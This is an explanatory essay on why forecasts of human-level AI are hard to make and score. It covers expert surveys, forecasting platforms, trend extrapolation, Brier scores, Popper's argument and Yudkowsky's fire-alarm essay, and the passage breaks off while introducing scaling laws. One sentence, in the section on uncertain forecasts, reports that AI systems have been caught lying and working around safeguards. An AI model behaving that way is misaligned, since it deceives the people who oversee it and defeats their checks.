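# Why forecasts of human-level AI are unreliable, and what a paradigm shift does to them

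## What is being predicted and how predictions are made

Forecasts of human-level AI are estimates of when computers will match people at most or all kinds of mental work. Computer scientists have made them since the 1950s. The early dates passed without human-level AI arriving, and current forecasts still differ by decades, although governments, investors and AI companies now plan around them. Some researchers think nobody can know the date. Others think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, has made it possible to calculate the date. A third group expects another change of method and gives little weight to any forecast made before it. Judging between these positions requires knowing what event the forecasters mean, how they arrive at a date, and how anyone could check it.

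### The event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. The term is loose, and organisations define it in different ways. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a lower standard, the well-educated adult, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They scored AI systems from 0% to 100% using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

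Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is achieved when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and both are met once machines could do the work, even if nobody employs them. Respondents placed the two events decades apart, although they sound nearly identical.

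That gap between "could" and "does" causes much confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND that language models mostly drafted and its human authors checked, separates three events: a capable system first exists, organisations use it widely, and the economy or the balance of power measurably changes. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

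### A date and its spread

A full forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year, and forecasters usually summarize it with two or three points. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance.

Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median year for AGI. The first has a 10th percentile of 2036 and a 90th of 2045, while the second has 2029 and 2110. A newspaper could report either forecast as "AGI in 2040", but they differ in ways that matter to a planner. The second forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2029, which the first considers very unlikely. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, the first forecast will look badly wrong, but the second will still be plausible. Some forecasters also assign a probability to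 AGI never arriving, and if it exceeds 10%, their forecast has no 90th percentile.

A forecast can also be conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. A reader who wants the unconditional probability has to allow separately for the chance that a war or financial collapse stops research.

### Four ways to make a forecast

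The oldest method is personal judgement, in which someone who knows the field states a date. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. Forecasters using this method can draw on everything they know, including half-formed impressions from the laboratory that no dataset contains, but nobody else can inspect their reasoning. If they give no probabilities, it is also hard to tell whether AGI arriving after five years would refute a forecast of "a decade" or roughly confirm it.

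Expert surveys collect many such judgements in a common form. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, though not everyone got every question. For each milestone, a respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The other half received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, which produced a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Averaging can hide disagreement between respondents. If half were sure of 2030 and half of 2070, the combined curve would look much like that of one very uncertain person. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents,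 though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from many people and reward accuracy through points or market prices. Participants can revise their predictions at any time, so the combined forecast responds to a new model much faster than an annual survey can. Every question needs written rules for deciding the answer, and for AGI that means choosing concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues argue that this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, since a narrow target is easier to meet than the broad idea it replaces. Rewards also weaken over long periods. In a market on a distant event, for example, a trader's money stays locked up until the question closes.

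To extrapolate a trend, an analyst plots a measurable quantity, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), fits a curve, and extends it to see when it crosses a chosen level. Another such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would pass 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, after 7.3 doublings, or a little over four years. The analyst must still judge whether completing month-long software tasks amounts to AGI or falls well short of it. Compute-based forecasts likewise depend on an assumption about how much computation human-level AI requires.

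These methods influence one another. Researchers who answer surveys have seen the trend charts, and platform forecasters read the surveys. Sarma and colleagues take the recent shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because independent methods share it, but they also warn that forecasting communities have common networks and incentives and can make correlated errors. That warning weakens the claim of independence, so agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be.

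### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone is a low standard. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help residents tell which days are more likely to be wet.

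The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q.

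Here is a small case with three invented questions, each about what AI will do before the end of a given year.

| Question | p | Outcome (o) | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model score above 90% on a named test? | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Will a model prove a named open conjecture? | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |
| Will a robot wire a new house unaided? | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is 0.137. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast made with little knowledge. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. Skill is 1 − score/baseline score, here 1 − 0.137/0.25, or about 0.45. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. One of the three events happened, so a constant forecast of one in three would have scored 0.222, and using that tougher baseline lowers the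 skill to about 0.38.

Three questions are also far too few. If the conjecture had been resolved, the same forecaster with the same beliefs would have scored 0.07, and skill against the 50% baseline would have risen to 0.72. A record is informative only over many questions, preferably ones that do not all depend on the same event.

No forecast of AGI's arrival has been resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the basic obstacles to judging anyone's calibration on the subject. Forecasts can be partly scored as years pass. If 2027 passes without HLMI, the survey's 10% forecast for that date will earn a squared error of 0.01, while a 0% forecast from someone who thinks HLMI is impossible will earn a perfect 0. Until AGI arrives, the most distant forecast will score best, even on the day before the arrival. Ten years without AGI also don't count as ten separate tests, since they all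 concern one event. Even AGI's arrival would be a single outcome, which cannot show whether a forecaster's 20% was well calibrated. Forecasters can build records on other, shorter-term questions, but good calibration on those does not guarantee good calibration on AGI.

### Paradigms, strict and loose

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it to mean a whole way of looking at a subject, which guides which facts scientists gather, how they gather them and what they count as an explanation. Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, takes place within a paradigm. A paradigm shift is a field's gradual move to a different framework, proposed after results that don't fit the old one have accumulated. A single experiment rarely decides the matter, because each framework does better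 on some tests and their supporters disagree about which tests matter.

*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, retells one of Kuhn's cases. Most seventeenth-century chemists felt no need to explain why some substances gained weight when roasted, because they found a change in weight no more puzzling than a change in colour or texture. In Antoine Lavoisier's time, chemists treated weight as the measure of how much matter was present, so a theory of burning had to explain the gain. A shift of this kind changes what a field measures, which makes it harder to extrapolate a measurement across the shift. The essay also criticises Kuhn for offering at most five examples to support a claim about all of science, so his pattern is a weak guide to how AI must develop.

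Machine-learning researchers use the word "paradigm" more casually, to mean the approach that most leading laboratories follow. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that use computation and data more efficiently.

People who count shifts in AI usually start with hand-written rules, in which programmers spelled out knowledge and logic. Neural networks replaced the rules with numerical connections that a program adjusts by learning from examples, though the two approaches coexisted for decades. Deep learning, which stacks many layers of these connections, became the dominant method from about 2012. The transformer usually comes next. It is a network design from 2017 that relates all parts of a text to one another and trains efficiently on parallel hardware.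 This made it possible to scale up large language models, which learn by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text. The latest candidate is training models to reason step by step before they answer, which OpenAI made widely known with its o1 model in 2024.

People disagree about which of these count as paradigm shifts. Shah and colleagues define a paradigm broadly enough to include everything from deep learning onwards, and they place chatbots and reasoning models on the same spectrum. They would see no shifts since 2012, while someone who counts the transformer and step-by-step reasoning would see two. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the argument over AGI itself resembles what Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. The claim that AGI needs another paradigm shift therefore requires a definition of "paradigm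 shift" as well as of AGI, because without one, two people could watch the same decade of research and disagree about whether a shift had occurred.

### What would make a forecast meaningful

People who call AGI forecasts meaningless may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one need not answer the others.

A forecast cannot be scored if nobody has defined the event well enough to tell whether it has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues did more than most to fix this with their percentage score. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims that AGI has arrived, finds that definitions of this kind leave open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the broader criticism that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack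 robust comparisons with human performance.

A forecast that can be scored may still be no better than a baseline guess made without any special knowledge. For rain, the obvious baseline is the long-run share of wet days, but there is no such record for AGI. A forecaster could assume a constant chance of AGI each year, but a 1% chance puts the median arrival 69 years away and a 3% chance puts it 23 years away, and the assumption gives no reason to prefer either rate. Anyone who claims that a forecast beats the baseline therefore has to specify which baseline they mean.

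The remaining test is whether the forecast should change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 if AGI came within five years. On average, the precaution is worth taking if the chance of that exceeds 10%. Two advisers who put the chance at 20% and 60% would therefore both recommend it, while advisers who say 5% and 15% would give opposite recommendations even though their estimates are closer. Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to dates when they say the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited operational consequence. They also point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. A rough forecast can pass this test without a track record, but even a precise, well-scored one fails if every plausible answer leads to the same action.

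## The case that the date cannot be known

Sceptics about AGI timelines often argue from older technologies. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it. The first commercially successful piston engine, Thomas Newcomen's pump for draining mines, started work in 1712. It condensed steam inside a cylinder so that the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and nobody understood atmospheric pressure until the 1640s. Someone who saw Hero's ball and wondered when steam would drive a useful machine had no way to estimate the date, because they couldn't have listed what was missing.

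Spaceflight is only a partial counterexample, because its pioneers also drew up many plans that nobody has carried out. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out in 1903 how a liquid-fuelled rocket could leave the Earth, more than fifty years before the first satellite. In the early 1950s Wernher von Braun published a detailed design for a crewed expedition to Mars, which has never flown. A reader at the time could not have told from the quality of the engineering which designs would fly within twenty years and which would still be on paper seventy years later. Defenders of timelines answer that money explains the difference, since a Mars expedition would have cost a great deal and earned nothing, while AGI would repay its makers. That is a fair point about AGI's chances, but it means that a forecaster has to predict what governments and investors will pay for as well as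 what engineers can build.

Sceptics argue that forecasts of both early and late AGI often turn the limits of the forecaster's knowledge into a number of years. People who expect it soon often reason that they can see no remaining obstacle, while people who expect it late often reason that they can see no way to build it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans notes in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024) that excitement about human-level AI has returned every few decades since 1946, so the feeling of being close is weak evidence that it is near.

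Examples like these show only that people failed to foresee some inventions. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove the stronger claim that nobody could have foreseen them.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper aimed *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) at theories, Marxism above all, in which history follows laws that let scholars foresee its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument in five steps, which come to this:

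1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends on step 2, which Popper defended by pointing to a contradiction. According to a discussion in Mises Wire, people who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. Someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery. Popper applied the same reasoning to machines, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl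 Popper*. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

Suppose AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. A forecaster who could describe that idea well enough to estimate how long engineers would need to apply it would already have had it. Popper's argument therefore rules out one way of dating AGI, which is to work out the missing discovery and count the steps that follow.

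This argument doesn't rule out putting a probability on the date. In 1980 no mathematician could write down a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a conjecture from the seventeenth century, but a mathematician could still have used the record of similar problems to estimate the chance that someone would prove it by 2000. Suppose she had looked at a large set of old and famous conjectures and found that each year mathematicians settled about 2% of those still open. She would have given any one of them a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of being settled within 20 years.

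Step 2 could therefore mean either that nobody can predict the content of a discovery or that nobody can say anything useful about when it will come. The contradiction proves only the first claim, but a sceptic needs the second to conclude that AGI timelines are impossible. Popper limited his own argument in the preface to his book, where he allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions and claimed to refute predictions only as far as new knowledge affects the outcome.

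The argument also applies only if human-level AI still requires a discovery. If training larger networks by known methods is enough, the date depends mostly on money, chips and electricity, and Popper's contradiction barely applies. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that progress is so simple. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he describes 14 common errors, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, or improvement by small steps in a known direction.

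Popper's remarks about eclipses are a stronger objection to timelines than his famous argument from contradiction. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse because they combine laws of the form "if X happens, Y will follow" with the knowledge that X holds. This works over long periods only in systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system is a rare example, but human society is none of the three. Popper thought that people who extrapolate history confuse laws, which hold everywhere, with trends, which describe one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind them change.

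The steady doubling of AI time horizons is a trend in this sense. Popper's distinction allows a conditional forecast, such as that models will complete month-long tasks by a certain year if laboratories keep adding computing power and improving their algorithms at the same rate. To make the forecast unconditional, a forecaster also needs a reason to think the rate will hold. They can assign a probability to that, but they have no law to derive it from. Some philosophers reject Popper's wider position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper failed to show that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. Even if such laws exist, a forecaster of AGI would still have to identify one.

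### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes a more practical case in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He cites leading scientists who misjudged how close a breakthrough in their own field was.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in December 1903. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908. He made the remark after a disappointing season of glider trials, and it may have reflected his mood as much as his judgement.

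In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". At the time, physicists split atoms by bombarding them with other particles, which used far more energy than it released, so Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Yudkowsky describes him as talking about fission, but physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom would split others, releasing more neutrons. He patented the idea in 1934 without knowing which element would work. The episode illustrates Popper's argument well, because both men had the same published evidence, but Szilard had an idea that nobody had had when Rutherford spoke. Even Szilard couldn't have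 dated the first reactor, because nobody had yet discovered uranium fission.

Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. In December 1942 he oversaw the first one, at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky remembers reading that Fermi, a year after his first estimate, predicted that useful power from fission was fifty years away. But Yudkowsky says he lost the citation, so that second estimate deserves little weight.

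Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this can be the case fifty years beforehand or two. A listener therefore learns very little from the estimate about which it is. He thinks confident predictions about the timing of big developments are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the same thing should happen in AI. First, the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, while most people who comment on it have average knowledge. If even Fermi was surprised, someone with no access to the leading project will be more surprised. Second, tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before one computer-science graduate with current tools could match in a week anything the whole research community could then do with neural networks.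 The most common answer was five. Researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels this year are ignoring the tools they will have later. Third, to know that AGI is decades away, someone would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and they are unlikely to know that until few pieces are left.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. The best recent scores were between 50% and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. Neither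 prediction had failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he took the hesitation as evidence against the panel's confidence, because researchers who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to say what it won't do in two.

The panellists' hesitation proves less than that, because Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that AI would not be able to do within two years. A panellist who was sure that AGI would not arrive by then could have said so at once, but naming the easiest task that AI will still fail is much harder. A researcher can be unsure which task that is and still have good reason to think that AGI is far beyond what AI will be able to do by then.

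A reader of Yudkowsky's essay illustrated part of the problem with a dice game in which someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, even the one that turns out to be the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, and the chance of a 1 within the next 20 rolls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A player who announces these figures is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone that the 1 is about to come up. If breakthroughs arrive this way, a timeline can give correct probabilities and still provide no warning that one is near.

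The game also makes Wright and Fermi look less foolish. If Wright had thought that flight had a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, his expected wait would have been fifty years, but he would still have given it a 4% chance of arriving within two. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance that he was wrong. Events this unlikely do happen, and a single surprise can't show whether a forecaster misjudged the odds or was unlucky.

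Such cases are also a biased sample. People repeat Wright's remark because he flew two years later, but they don't repeat the remarks of those who correctly said that something was fifty years off. Yudkowsky concedes that people who called flight decades away were right while it was still decades away. In all three of his cases the experts were too pessimistic, but the early AI researchers who promised human-level machines within a generation were too optimistic. To learn how often experts misjudge a date, a historian would have to choose technologies without regard to how they turned out, and then find every dated forecast about them.

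A few examples can still teach a lot to someone who starts with no idea what to expect. Fermi's case is enough to refute the belief that the people building a technology always see it coming. But more examples of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias in how people choose them. The cases are good evidence that a technology can arrive soon even when an expert is confident that it is far off. They don't show how often such confidence is misplaced, and they give no reason to think that AGI is close.

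### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They are concerned more with what a government may do with such an estimate than with whether forecasters can produce one. Much of their reasoning, though not all, also applies to AGI dates.

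A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents different choices might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Narayanan and Kapoor think no suitable class exists for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or lose control of one.

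The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who takes the risk far more seriously, agrees that it is hard to estimate. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he notes that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species emerged from an older one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Online forecasters call this trading of comparisons "reference class tennis". Forecasts of dates are just as open to it. AGI might resemble a mathematical conjecture that takes centuries to prove, or the atomic bomb, which came less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

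Without past cases, a forecaster might rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with attempts to calculate the computing power needed for AGI, which assume that an AI system would need roughly as many operations as a human brain and then assume a figure for the brain. They are criticising the timeline itself, since a forecaster who gets either assumption wrong will put AGI in the wrong decade.

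Forecasters who have neither past cases nor a theory must rely on judgement, and their judgements of extinction risk differ widely. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another. Among the AI experts, the median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as a sign that participants were reporting attitudes they already held, because there was little evidence that could persuade anyone.

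A good record on other questions might show whose judgement to trust, but it is little help in judging estimates of very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never announces anything below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, announcing p when the true probability is q adds an average penalty of (p − q)². The second forecaster incurs this penalty only when q is below 0.01, so the average over all events is the integral of (0.01 − q)² from 0 to 0.01, about 0.0000003. Individual scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average score over N events has a standard error of √(0.1/N), which shrinks to the size of the penalty only when N is about a trillion. No forecaster will ever answer that many questions, so someone who exaggerates a one-in-a-million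 risk ten-thousandfold can keep an excellent record.

This part of the argument does not apply to AGI dates. Few forecasters think the chance of AGI within twenty years is one in a million. They disagree about whether it is, say, 10% or 30%, and a forecaster who habitually says 30% when the truth is 10% incurs an extra penalty of 0.04 on each question. By the same rough calculation, that error becomes as large as the noise after about 60 questions. The doubt about similarity remains. A planner would learn little about AGI from sixty good forecasts about elections, and might learn somewhat more from sixty about AI benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill in predicting later ones, but they complain that the milestones with clear rules are often too narrow to matter. For example, they agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine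 intelligence parity" before 2040, because the rules defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in policy because, under a principle of liberal government, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A forecaster's guess of 10% doesn't meet that standard. A company can risk its own money on a guess, but a government ban on the open release of AI models burdens people who may have good reasons to reject the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers ignore surveys that only aggregate researchers' estimates, and adopt measures that help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

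A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's unclear how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. A policy that does well if the risk is negligible may do badly if it is high, so a government needs to consider both cases. Their demand for justification is sound, but it applies equally to a decision to leave AI alone. They say that whoever wants to limit freedom has more to justify, but this is a political view, and someone who fears a catastrophe more than an unnecessary rule can reasonably reject it.

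Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. Her point is strongest for questions that resolve within a few years. If an official says only that AGI is "a distant possibility", nothing that happens in the next five years could count against the claim. A 5% chance by 2031 is at least an estimate that others can compare with their own.

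### What an uncertain forecast is good for

People who agree that nobody knows the date draw opposite conclusions. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that society should go ahead with it. Yudkowsky thinks ignorance of the date is a reason to start preparing at once. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien fleet that will land in thirty years. Nobody would put off thinking about it until year 29.

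Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, inferring "not soon" from "nobody knows when". That doesn't follow, because an event at an unknown date may be close. Alexander wrote this weeks after the release of GPT-4, which he thought "sort of" qualified as AGI. That example is open to dispute, since GPT-4 fell far short of AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed, but his logic doesn't depend on it.

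For the same reason, sceptics can't treat a date after mid-century as the default. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years may be wrong, but they aren't contradicting an established estimate. If the arguments for long timelines are as weak as those for short ones, doubt should widen a forecast in both directions.

This argument doesn't determine how wide the range of dates should be, though. Alexander suggests that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule fails when the statements concern dates. Someone who knows nothing would have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which leaves no chance of it arriving in between. So ignorance alone doesn't yield a timeline, early or late. Every timeline depends on some belief about how AI develops, and readers are entitled to ask what that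 belief is.

A weakly supported number can still be enough to act on. Szilard later recalled that in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed Fermi to say what he meant by a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people might die of it. Fermi had no reference class and no track record with nuclear weapons, and the chain reaction he thought unlikely proved possible. But his estimate was specific enough for Rabi to see that they disagreed more about what to do than about physics.

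Ajeya Cotra, who has built influential AI timelines, tries to be fair to both camps. In *Science and speculation* (2026) she compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence, because a system that admitted them would go wrong more often. For this reason she has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor, though she strongly disagrees with them about AI. She expects that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI. But strict standards take time to meet. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus, and Cotra fears that we won't have that long with AI.

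Arrhenius, like Wright and Fermi, is an example chosen with hindsight, and a fair sample would include speculative warnings from the 1890s that came to nothing. He also made a kind of prediction that Popper accepted. He calculated how much warming would follow if carbon dioxide rose by a given amount, which didn't require him to guess when anyone would make a discovery. His case supports taking early conditional reasoning about AI seriously, such as arguments about what a system would do if it had certain abilities, but it gives much less support to early predictions of when AI will reach human level.

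Cotra's observation that AI is now developing in public is harder to dismiss. She recalls that ten or fifteen years ago, people worried that superintelligence might arrive without warning. Instead, companies have released systems that act on their own on the internet, and researchers have collected thousands of public examples of such systems lying or working around safeguards. Fermi's group also built and measured a series of smaller piles before the one in the squash court, but wartime secrecy hid them from the public. Outsiders can watch AI systems improve, so the world's surprise at the atomic bomb is a poorer guide to AI, at least for changes that show up in public first. Even so, researchers struggle to keep their measurements up to date. The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When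 Cotra's colleagues there tried to test tools from late 2025, some participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they feared having to work without AI, and the experiment broke down.

Planners can also use forecasts without trusting any date in them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but that officials don't have to ask for them as probabilities. Sarma and colleagues liken AGI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They also want agencies to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans,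 such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Their review was largely machine-drafted and its figures need checking at their source, but a reader can assess its advice on planning without them.

Triggers like these partly answer Yudkowsky's worry that no event will ever convince everyone that AGI is near. He compares people waiting for such an event to students in a 1968 experiment who stayed seated in a room filling with smoke because nobody else had moved. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but an alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. One reader of his essay pointed out that people also respond to alarms because schools drill them to. An agency that has agreed on its trigger and rehearsed its response will have less to argue about when the trigger occurs.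 It still has to choose the trigger well, and nobody knows how long before AGI a given milestone will come.

If plans can be made robust in this way, better timelines may not be worth much more effort. The technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in which governments that act early don't know enough about a technology, and those that wait find it hard to change. Forecasting alone doesn't resolve this dilemma, because even when people know a capability is coming, someone still has to write the rules, test the systems and bring the right people together. Much of that work depends on details that nobody can see until the systems exist. On this view, forecasters did their most useful work when they persuaded people that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and refining the forecasts further brings diminishing returns.

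How fast the returns diminish depends on the decision. The precaution in the earlier example costs 1 unit, prevents a loss of 10 and is worth taking when the chance of AGI within five years exceeds 10%. For a planner who puts the chance at 20%, research that would move the estimate to either 15% or 25% is worth nothing, because the planner would take the precaution in both cases. If the research were instead equally likely to move the estimate to 5% or 35%, the planner would still take the precaution at 35%, at a cost of 1, but would skip it at 5% and accept an expected loss of 0.5. The average cost would fall from 1 to 0.75, so the research would be worth up to 0.25. A government choosing whether to fund work on timelines should therefore first ask which of its decisions are close enough to a threshold for a believable result to change them.

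## The case that deep learning made the date calculable

Researchers who train neural networks can make conditional predictions of roughly the kind Popper accepted. They can calculate in advance how much better a language model will become at predicting text if it is given ten times as much text and ten times as many adjustable connections. Nobody could do this for programs built from hand-written rules, because those improved mainly when programmers thought of better rules. The case for a calculable date is that, while the field keeps to deep learning, a forecaster can estimate how much computation AGI needs, measure how fast companies are getting more of it, and calculate when they will have enough.

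### What scaling laws predict

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). One equation, known as a scaling law, fitted the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the connections that training adjusts, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Other researchers later got different constants from the same experiments but kept the form of the equation.

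DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. For those values the equation gives a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the loss falls to 1.81, or 0.12 above the floor. Training compute grows in proportion to N times D, so halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundred times as much compute. Such predictions work even for models trained with far more compute than the ones used to make them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how its engineers predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

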